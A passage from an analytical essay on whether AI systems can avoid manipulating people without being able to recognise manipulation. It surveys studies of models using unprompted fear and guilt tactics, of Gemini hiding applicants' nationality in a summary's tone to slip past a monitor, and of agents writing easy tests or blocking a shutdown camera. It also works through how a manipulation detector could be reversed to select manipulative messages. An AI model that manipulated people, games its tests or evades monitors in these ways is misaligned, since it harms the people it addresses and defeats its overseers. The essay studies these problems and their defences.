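Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about what the characters believed. GPT-5 completed 350 of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, but failed the matching questions for 74 of those 350. So it sometimes created a false belief but could not correctly describe the beliefs involved when asked. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer counted as failure, and Slater and colleagues can't explain the mismatch. They also say that shortcuts could account for some of the model's successes. If a model can plant false beliefs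 more reliably than it can report them, asking it about beliefs is a poor test of whether it can deceive.

### Tactics nobody asked for

The largest of these studies involved no special training. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investments and dietary supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, all participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

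In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone, compared with 30.3% when its instructions called for such tactics. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other people or groups. An appeal to fear need not be deceptive, so some of the 8.8% may have complied with the instruction. But nobody had asked the model to use these tactics, and having a goal was apparently enough to produce them.

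Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the model more successful. Among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position on a policy question, about 49% changed sides when the model was told to manipulate them, 46% when it had only the hidden goal, and 31% after reading the cards. The first two figures do not differ significantly, although the tactics were more than three times as common in the first group. Instructions to manipulate did help in some other experiments, such as when the model was trying to strengthen participants' preference for a particular investment.

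Participants were somewhat more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model attacked other people or cast doubt on the participant's environment. They were less likely to do so where it appealed to fear or guilt. This does not prove that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may have used them mainly when people were already resisting.

A developer who measured only whether people changed their minds would thus miss many manipulative attempts, while counting only tactics would reveal little about whether they worked. The attempts matter more for premise 1. Gemini used manipulative tactics without being told to, but it is not an example of a system that lacks any representation of manipulation. It could also produce the tactics when told to, as the first group's results show, so it had learned something about what they are.

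Whether it used that knowledge in the other 8.8% is still unknown. Researchers could investigate this by training a probe on a model's internal activity while it follows instructions to manipulate, then applying the probe to replies in which the model uses the same tactics unprompted. If the probe recognised those replies too, the model would have carried information that marked them as manipulative while writing them, and a developer might be able to use that information to stop them. If it did not, the replies would be better candidates for manipulation that nothing in the model represents, although the probe might have missed the information.

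## Systems that do not model people

The language models in these experiments were trained on text people wrote, so even o3, which asked its human targets almost nothing, had learned a great deal about people in general. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems without this knowledge. Such a system could not plan to frighten the council, because it would have no information about what frightens people. Its developers would not have to define manipulation or trust that the system was disposed to avoid it. If the system could still speak freely and do useful work, premise 2 would be false, because the system would avoid manipulation without being able to recognise it.

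### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, called one version of this idea a behaviorist genie. He used "genie" to mean an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and behaviorists were psychologists who tried to explain what people do without referring to their minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that never models minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. For example, it might know how much water a town uses in August but be unable to work out what the residents believe about droughts. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

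Arbital describes two ways to build a system that does not model people. In the first, the AI may be able to improve itself, and it must notice whenever a problem might become one about minds and then use an approved model. In the second, the developers use only algorithms they understand, prevent the AI from improving itself and limit its capabilities by hand. People might have to approve each new subject before the AI can study it, and they would never approve manipulating its programmers as a subject.

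The first design needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person or something that people partly affect, such as the river. The river's level in a dry week depends on how much water residents take, and they may take more if they expect a shortage. The second design depends on people staying vigilant, which would be hard if the AI tried to open a new subject about humans every second.

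One commenter on Arbital thought it would be shocking if anyone gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that stayed under control until it started thinking about people. Such an AI would probably have a deeper fault that would cause trouble in some other way.

### Passing inspection

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a fuller case for advanced AI that does not model people. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on data from made-up cities, and the designs look reasonable. Designs that look good are more likely to be good if the AI knows only about transit, because an AI that knows what people approve of can produce designs that look good without being good.

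Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 designs are good, and that 18 of those look good to the developers. If the AI knows nothing about the developers, perhaps 8 of the 80 bad designs also look good, so a design that passes inspection is good about 69% of the time. If the AI has learned what impresses the developers, perhaps 64 of the bad designs look good, and the figure falls to 22%. The developers are equally careful in both cases, but in the second their inspection is no longer independent of the designs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

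Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't solve the problem completely. If developers keep rebuilding a system until its designs look right, they may select designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than an AI's own search for approval, but the same kind of selection taught the invented mediator to open with the dry taps. Leaving out human models prevents only planned manipulation, so developers would also have to avoid tuning the system on signatures or approval.

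### Close to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that bugs may lead developers to build something slightly different from what they intended, so developers should want every design near the intended one to be safe. A faulty AI that knows nothing about people might solve puzzles forever, but one with a detailed model of what people want could do much worse, for instance if a programming error made it pursue the opposite. They write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", because an AI with a good psychological model can also predict which mistakes people will make and how they will respond to it.

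One reader called this magical thinking. Suppose a police data scientist trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. Nobody would object that this model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime. The example is persuasive because the model only produces probabilities. But a burglar who stole it could enter several planned burglaries and choose the one that detectives were least likely to solve. A prediction is closer to misuse when something uses it to choose actions, which is why premise 4 mentions "the power to choose messages". The mediator has that power, unlike the police model.

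Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties. It is not obvious how an AI that only proves theorems, for example, would make the future better. Someone would have to turn useful tasks into precise ones that do not refer to people, and precise specifications usually leave out things that people care about. Tasks that seem unrelated to people also contain information about them. A transit system is designed for passengers, and even a puzzle reveals something about its designer. Finally, systems that model people may perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people, because it is worth doing either very well or not at all.

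### What overseers can see

In 2021 Garrabrant discussed the subject with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and explained what he now meant by "close". He still thought that a system that models people might start manipulating them, but he was more concerned that its overseers couldn't tell if it did. He suggested that after twenty years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable AI and see whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish an AI that was trying to manipulate people from one that was modelling them for legitimate reasons. If developers banned all thinking about people, overseers would only have to check whether the AI was thinking about people at all.

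Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic. He argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on how people train it. An AI for physics can know little about people even if they provide the feedback, whereas one for sales and marketing has to know a lot.

Garrabrant pointed out that the training methods he and Shah were discussing have people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results. Whether a physics result is correct doesn't depend on who checks it, but people's judgments of reasoning contain information about the people. Shah agreed, and guessed that such feedback might give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, a number he admitted making up, but a marketing AI perhaps 1% more. He still thought the feedback was worth using, because an AI that had to discover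 how to reason without human guidance would be harder to build, and its reasoning could be "wild".

Shah also expected ignorance to protect people less as AI became more capable. A science AI far more intelligent than any human might start studying the world to gain more resources. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn against them. He hoped that an AI trained with human oversight would by then really be trying to help. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on ignorant systems forever. He thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk and that researchers should explore both, while Shah considered human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work.

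Garrabrant and Shah disagreed mostly about AI for science, and the river mediator is at the other end of Shah's scale. Its whole task is to talk to people about what they want, so it could not do most of its job if it were banned from thinking about people. Without the ban, Garrabrant's worry applies in full. The mediator's overseers might see that it was thinking about the councillors' fear, but not whether it meant to calm them or use their fear to get a signature.

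### Three ways to prevent manipulation

Byrnes, who doubts that manipulation has a stable definition, has described three ways to keep an AI from manipulating people. Developers could disable its ability to manipulate, hide the existence of people from it, or make it averse to manipulation. He assumes that an AI will by default teach itself to manipulate people if doing so helps it reach another goal, such as earning money.

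This is why he thinks disabling the skill would fail. Developers might switch off a module that handles manipulation, but an advanced AI also needs a general ability to learn new skills, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. It could use that ability to relearn manipulation.

Current language models may not have a separate module for modeling people that could be switched off. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched several open models for the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that mattered most for false-belief tests, and tried to exclude those that were important for language in general. Overwriting as few as one parameter in 100,000 made most of the models much worse at the tests, while random changes did not. But it also made them worse at reproducing long passages, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge and understanding.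 The crucial parameters helped the models keep track of word order, and Wu and colleagues found no such weak point in a model that handles word order differently. So the changes seem to have damaged something the models needed for reading, which in turn made them worse at theory of mind.

Making manipulation aversive requires a detector that responds whenever the AI manipulates someone, or even considers it, and makes the AI drop the thought. Byrnes finds this the most promising of the three approaches, though perhaps not very promising. He thinks researchers can build a detector that mostly works, but it may be impossible to build one that always works. The AI must also not want to sabotage the detector. This approach does not avoid premise 2, because it relies on a detector.

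Hiding the existence of people is closest to what Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, which is training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. Some successful systems already need very little information about people. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Garrabrant mentioned programs that play Go. But a mediator has to read what the councils write and answer them, and language models learn to do this from enormous amounts of text by people, much of it about people. The mediator's developers would have to try something narrower, such as removing the text that teaches manipulation.

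### Removing knowledge from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a different kind of dangerous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted language models that knew little about subjects relevant to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with questions that were harmless in themselves. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

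Their filter began with a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Milder versions passed some or all of these documents to a small AI classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

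| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subjects, multiple choice | 43% | 35% |
| Dangerous subjects, each answer rated separately | 36% | 24% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% |

The filtered model did better on the multiple-choice questions than the 25% or so expected from guessing, but not when it had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Filtering barely reduced its general abilities.

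The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models improved on that material but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training failed much sooner, even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia articles.

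But a model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that without the summaries, the filtered model did little better than guessing. When the prompt included the right summary, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

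For an AI mediator, every conversation is like a prompt with the summary included. The councillors will describe the summer when the taps ran dry, and may say outright that they are terrified of another one. Filtering the training data cannot hide these facts, because the mediator learns them from the conversation. What matters is whether it has the skill to work out how to use them.

Filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the document. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about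 a 30th. The model with token filtering scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

### Facts and social skills

A medical phrase is fairly easy to recognise, but lessons in manipulation can appear in any kind of text. A developer could remove handbooks on high-pressure selling much more easily than everything in novels, advice columns and family arguments that shows how guilt works. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

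Grammar is a useful comparison because models can learn grammatical patterns from sentences that do not contain them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 patterns. They estimated how much each sentence had influenced the models' learning of each pattern. For 14 of the patterns, fewer than one in five of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern. They then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed a similar random set.

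If manipulation is like this, a developer could remove every guilt trip from the training data and the model could still learn about guilt from the rest. But Dai and colleagues were able to find the sentences that taught a model indirectly, and removing them made a difference. A developer might be able to do the same for manipulation, but would first have to train a model on all the data and work out which sentences had taught it to manipulate.

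The contrast between facts and skills has exceptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments on both. In most of them, removing mentions of people or places kept models from learning facts about them, while models often learned grammar despite filtering. But in one experiment, models could not learn grammatical patterns from indirect examples, and in another, models recalled facts although the names involved had never occurred together in training.

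O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which take no precise knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. Manipulation can involve precise knowledge or only a general tendency. A confidence trick with twelve steps requires precise knowledge, but playing on a fear that someone has just mentioned requires very little.

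It takes some theory of mind, which models seem to acquire from training on a great deal of ordinary text. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested two families of open models on false-belief stories at different stages of training. Only two models, both fairly large and trained on a lot of text, did better than chance overall, and only late in training. Wording easily skewed the predictions of even these two. If a story ended with where a character "thinks" an object is, they tended to predict a false belief even when the character had seen someone move the object.

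Researchers don't know which texts teach this ability. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, suggest future experiments on the question. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) points out that much of the training data, such as news articles, probably doesn't require keeping track of people with different beliefs, so only part of the data may be relevant. But if a developer removed the stories and conversations that do require it, the mediator would have trouble following a negotiation between two councils that believe different things.

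So the success with biology and medicine carries over only in part. Filtering could probably make a mediator worse at specialised techniques of manipulation. But none of these experiments removed a social skill, and the evidence on grammar and false beliefs suggests that removing one would be much harder without damaging the model's ability to converse. Developers can now build a system that knows almost nothing about people, or one that talks well with them, but no one has shown how to build one that does both.

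### What remains of the mediator's job

The towns could still use a system of the first kind for part of the work:

| Task | Without a model of the parties |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the river | Yes, with a fixed table of water use |
| Checking whether a draft meets each town's stated limits | Yes |
| Finding a plan that both towns rate highly | Yes, if they supply ratings |
| Noticing that a rating rests on a mistaken belief | No |
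| Explaining the risk of drought | Only in words that someone wrote in advance |
| Calming a council, or deciding what to tell the other one | No |

The third and fourth tasks show what the towns would lose. Suppose each council rates two plans from 0 to 100, and a program recommends the plan whose ratings have the larger product, a rule that favours plans acceptable to both sides. The upstream council gives 60 to a small release of water for a low fee and 70 to a large release for a high fee. The frightened downstream council gives them 50 and 80. The products are 3,000 and 5,600, so the program recommends the large release.

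If the downstream councillors had known that the river runs short only one summer in ten, they might have rated the plans 70 and 40. The products would then be 4,200 and 2,800, and the program would recommend the small release. The program cannot detect the mistake, because it has only the numbers and no information about why the council chose them. It did not cause the councillors' fear and cannot deliberately make it worse, but it recommends an expensive plan because of that fear.

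The towns could reduce this problem by having the program send both councils the same river records before they rate anything. Whoever decides how to present those records would need to know that people who remember a drought may overlook the nine good summers. The program can do without a model of the councillors only because the person who writes its messages has one. This approach resembles limiting a mediator to a fixed set of safe messages, and it works only for questions the writer foresaw.

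The towns would need a human mediator for anything else, including the calming that Hale and Gratch's AI mediator did. Premise 2 therefore still holds for the conversational part of the job, but it doesn't apply to the calculations, because the program that does them does not produce free-form language and the towns can safely use it as long as nobody tunes its recommendations to win more signatures.

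## Removing the incentive, or following a positive standard

A program that recommends water plans is safe as long as nobody tunes it to win signatures, and the same might be true of a mediator that talks. If it gained nothing by frightening the council, it might speak freely for years without manipulating anyone, even if it could not recognise manipulation. Premise 2 would then be false. Developers could also give the mediator a better goal than winning signatures, such as explaining the agreement clearly, and hope that messages that meet this standard are not manipulative.

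### From message to reward

Suppose developers train the river mediator by trial and error. It scores ten points whenever the downstream council signs, and up to five points for clarity, which an independent reader judges. Its message can then affect its reward in two ways:

- message → council's opinion of the fee → signature → reward
- message → clarity → reward

Suppose also that the council signs 50% of the time after the informative summary and 70% of the time after the frightening one, and that the reader gives the informative summary four points for clarity and the frightening one three. The informative summary then earns nine points on average and the frightening one ten, so training favours the frightening one.

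Researchers call a drawing of such arrows a causal influence diagram. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. Here the council's opinion lies on such a path. Developers could stop rewarding signatures, but the towns want an agreement, and most other measures of success, such as residents' ratings, also depend on what people think.

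*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the reward but calculating it as if the action had not changed the opinion. The mediator's developers would choose a default action, such as sending the draft agreement with no summary, and estimate how the council would vote in that case. If the council would sign 40% of the time, both summaries earn four points for signatures, and their rewards differ only because of clarity.

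| Summary | Ordinary score | Score with the opinion held at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Frightening | 7 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

In their 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of method as hiding an incentive rather than removing it. The frightening summary would still win more signatures from the real council, but the training calculation doesn't include those signatures.

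### A person in the way

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried the idea on a toy problem. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path earns ten points, but a person is standing on it. The long way round earns one point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

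However, if the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent can respond to changes it didn't set out to cause. The same behavior is less reassuring in a mediator. A mediator trained this way would gain nothing by frightening the council, but if a newspaper story had already frightened the council, the mediator could still gain by calling the vote that afternoon.

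The method is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Political beliefs are one example. Developers don't want to list which beliefs an AI should encourage, so they give it no incentive to encourage any.

The designers still have to do some modelling, because they must decide what counts as delicate, find a way to observe it and estimate how it would develop by default. The simplest estimate is that it stays as it is, which requires only a record of what the councillors thought beforehand. But designers also need to know what reward a message would earn if the council read it and kept its opinion. Nobody can observe such a council, and when effects unfold over several steps, designers can't find the answer through experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They do all this before anyone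 uses the mediator, and the mediator itself need not contain any of these models.

### Manipulation without a motive

Removing the incentive makes the mediator indifferent to the council's fear, but doesn't make it try to avoid causing that fear. If the independent reader had found the frightening summary punchier and given it four and a half points for clarity, it would have beaten the other summary by 8.5 to 8 on the path-specific score.

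Farquhar and colleagues recognise this problem and say that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. The councillors' memory of the drought seems less stable, since innocently swapping two sentences can set off their fear.

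In their second experiment, which tested a case without stability, simulated users of a recommender system became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same favourite topics.

The invented mediator with ten answers had no incentive to manipulate anyone either, yet it sometimes did. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can also learn manipulative habits from the text they imitate, and these habits can survive even if later training never rewards them. In Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations, Gemini rarely used manipulative tactics when it wasn't given a hidden goal, but it still used some. This suggests that removing a training incentive could also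 prevent most manipulation but not all of it, although a goal given in an instruction is not the same as a training incentive.

Incentive removal is more useful alongside a detector. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, an imperfect detector worked far better when the mediator chose at random from the drafts that passed than when the mediator searched them for one that would get signatures. Developers who remove the reason to search can therefore use a much weaker detector.

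### Penalising the change

Developers could instead penalize an AI for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users made more predictable choices when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences.

To penalise such shifts, they had to estimate what users would have wanted without them. Their two baselines were the users' original preferences and the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The recommender then earned points when the items people chose were also valuable under those baseline preferences. The table shows the average value of the chosen items over ten rounds.

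| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their original preferences | By their preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty looks best when judged only by users' preferences after it has changed them. Their choices had slightly negative value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat but prevented most of the change in preferences.

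These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. A real company could not safely experiment on its customers this way, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change, using 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen. Recommenders trained on this model behaved similarly. The three values added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, and the lower total included a score of −1.24 by the users' original preferences. So the same model that let one recommender avoid shifting users' preferences also let another learn to shift them. This fits premises 3 and 4 well, although the users were simulated and the researchers had chosen a setting where shifting preferences was rewarded.

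A penalty for changing opinions could also punish the mediator for correcting the councillors' mistake about droughts, which resembles Byrnes's first objection to Harms's rule. A path-specific objective wouldn't punish the correction, but it wouldn't reward it either. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines will sometimes penalise harmless changes, and they don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences fixed.

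### One step at a time

Some manipulation takes many messages. The mediator could mention the dry taps in every weekly update, so that the council is frightened by the time it votes. Each update earns little immediate reward, but ordinary training also rewards it for the signature that follows weeks later.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that breaks this link. It credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. A weekly update about dry taps would score well only if the overseer thought it was a good idea. If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, the system could still learn the best long-term plan.

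The most relevant of their three experiments involved loan applications. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers used invented data in which the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

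With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor hardly ever objected. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a strength, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the new summary included a warning that the applicant had very little money left over. The river summaries also present the same facts with a different emphasis. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

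In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the programs scored lower on the model's own tests but were better programs. The last experiment used a simple simulated agent that earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. There were two boxes, and a camera was supposed to end the task after the first one went in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped.

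The method is attractive because the overseer did not have to spot any of these tricks. But the approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summaries, the trained model went back to hiding nationality in the summaries' tone. The mediator's overseer would therefore have to judge each message before finding out whether the council signed.

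MONA does not help with the frightening summary, because that is a single message. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear in a single reply. They also prove that the system keeps an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. A mediator rated by residents can gain by pleasing or alarming them, and one rated by an independent overseer can gain by impressing the overseer. The overseer also has to recognise manipulative messages, so part of the modelling moves from the mediator to the overseer.

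Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent side effects either, as the first row of the recommender table shows. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseers can't foresee, and because they think developers can still catch most bad behaviour in other ways.

### An explainer who doesn't care

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a more general version of indifference, in which an AI would give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. He finds this attractive because it matches the intuition that people's choices should be their own, but he rejects it.

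Byrnes's reason is that the most important job for advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. To explain them well, the AI has to notice where its listeners are confused and plan how to clear up the confusion, like "a disagreeable nerd" who wants them to understand. That plan aims at a particular state of the listener's mind. Byrnes doubts that the brain-like AI he has in mind could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood.

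A defender of incentive removal could answer by separating what the council understands from what it decides:

message → council's understanding → vote

Suppose the mediator earns points when councillors can say how often the river runs short, what the upstream town would do and what they would pay, and its score doesn't depend on how they vote. It then has a reason to explain the agreement well but no reason to prefer that they sign it, like a teacher who wants the class to understand a debate but doesn't mind which side they take.

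Byrnes anticipates part of this answer. He grants that such an AI nominally aims at people's beliefs, but says that beliefs and desires are entangled. If a council learns that only one summer in ten is dry, it will probably want to pay less. That alone gives the mediator no reason to favor a particular fee, because the mediator would earn the same points if the lesson made the council want to pay more. Byrnes's objection therefore rules out complete indifference, but the mediator can still be indifferent to what the council decides.

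The separation is only as good as the test of understanding. People may remember a frightening summary better than a calm one, so the mediator could earn more points by frightening them. If the test covers the agreement's benefits but not its drawbacks, the mediator will teach only the benefits. Whoever writes the test needs to know which omissions would mislead the council.

### Something better to aim at

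A test of understanding is one way to apply a positive standard. Perhaps the simplest such standard is to say what is true and relevant. A mediator can use the river records to check what is true without knowing anything about the councillors. Relevance is harder to judge without that knowledge, since the nine good summers matter so much only because the councillors have forgotten them. Both river summaries meet the standard unless it also covers order and emphasis.

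A more demanding standard is to choose whatever best shows people the reasons for and against a decision. On Klenk's account, following this standard would avoid manipulation. The mediator would never have to classify the frightening summary as manipulative, so this standard comes closest to what opponents of premise 2 want. But the mediator would still have to predict which summary helps these particular councillors understand, so premise 3 would still apply.

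### What developers have written down

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, combines positive standards with prohibitions. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant". It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

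These rules apply directly to the river summaries. The ban on deception covers false impressions created by technically true statements or "selective emphasis". But Claude may also choose what to emphasize out of kindness. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have saved it, Claude shouldn't simply say that nothing could have been done. It may point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. To apply both rules, a model has to know what impression its emphasis will leave.

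Anthropic acknowledges that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be complicated, and wants Claude to draw it using its whole understanding of human ethics. Anthropic also does not try to keep Claude ignorant of manipulation. Its honesty rules for Claude cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude may, for example, compile a research report on manipulation tactics.

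In early 2025, OpenAI summarised one principle of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, as helping users make their own best decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". This is close to incentive removal, since an assistant with no agenda has less reason to manipulate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule from that period against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views", which concerns what users might do with the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes they describe concern other matters, such as how the model should talk to teenagers.

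Writing a rule for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will be disposed to follow it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledged that the company's models did not yet fully reflect it.

### The disclosure test

Anthropic's constitution also offers a rule of thumb. If Claude is trying to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that it expects the person would be upset to learn about, this is "a red flag for manipulation". The rule seems to make a definition of manipulation unnecessary, because the mediator only has to ask whether it could tell the council what it was doing.

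The politician who praises the environment only to win votes would not want to tell voters so, and therefore fails the first half of the rule. Mike passes the first half because he is open about his guilt trip, but he may well fail the second because Janice could be upset about it. The cafeteria manager might pass both if his pupils didn't mind where he put the salad. The rule is therefore stricter than a ban on hidden influence and more lenient than Klenk's account.

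The second half requires predicting how the person would react. Byrnes notes that someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards, so the test should use what the person would have said beforehand. It also requires separating objections to the method from distress at the news. A council might be upset to learn that its dam is cracked, but that doesn't make the warning manipulative.

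The mediator could avoid this prediction by telling people what it is doing and letting them object. But it can't list everything about a message, so it must choose what to mention. The councillors probably won't mind if it tells them, "I began with the drought," but they will be angry if it tells them, "I began with the drought because that makes you less likely to question the fee." To make the second disclosure, the mediator must know how its opening affects the council's judgment, so the test still depends on the knowledge that premise 3 requires.

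Disclosure works without that knowledge in one important case. A mediator that writes a hundred drafts and sends the one most likely to win a signature can disclose this, even if it has no idea why that draft works. Its developers can predict that many people would object, and can forbid the practice in advance without any model of the councillors. But a mediator that opens by mentioning the dry taps out of habit, with nothing to gain, has no such practice to disclose. It can tell the council everything it knows about its choice of words without revealing anything they would object to.

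## Whether recognising manipulation gives the ability to manipulate

A mediator that knows how its opening affects the council's judgment can use that knowledge to avoid the opening or to choose it. Premise 4 is that an AI can manipulate people if it has a model of how messages affect them and can choose which messages to send. If so, developers who equip a mediator to avoid manipulation also equip it to manipulate.

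### Reversing the detector

The mediator with ten answers has a detector that catches 90% of the manipulative uses of its seven risky answers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it flags 126 answers that would manipulate the resident and 56 that would do no harm. An honest mediator would withhold these 182 answers and send the rest, but a dishonest one could send only the 182. About 69% of those would manipulate someone, compared with 14% of the answers sent by a mediator with no detector.

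The reversed mediator still manipulates only 126 residents in total, fewer than the 140 that the mediator without a detector manipulates by accident. It can't exceed 140 while it has only one answer to each question, because the detector doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate. The detector helps it much more if it can choose what to say. Suppose it can send each resident any of the seven risky answers, whatever they asked, and that whether one answer works on a resident is unrelated to whether another does. If it chooses at random, it manipulates 20% of residents, because each risky answer works on one in five. The detector flags at least one of the seven answers for about 88% of residents. If the mediator sends each of them a flagged answer, it manipulates about 61% of all residents.

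The reversal therefore needs a supply of draft messages in which manipulative ones aren't too rare. If only ten drafts in 1,000 would manipulate the listener, the same detector flags nine of them along with 99 harmless drafts, so only about 8% of the flagged drafts are manipulative.

The detector also has to be accurate about the particular resident being targeted. If it read only the text, it couldn't tell one resident from another, and a mediator that sent only flagged answers would manipulate 20% of the people who received them, not much more than 14%. A flag also means only that an answer bypasses a resident's judgment, not that the resident will act in a particular way. The drought answer might frighten some people into accepting the fee, and an answer about rising costs might frighten others into rejecting it, so a manipulator who wants signatures also has to predict which way an answer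 will push a resident.

### From known tricks to new ones

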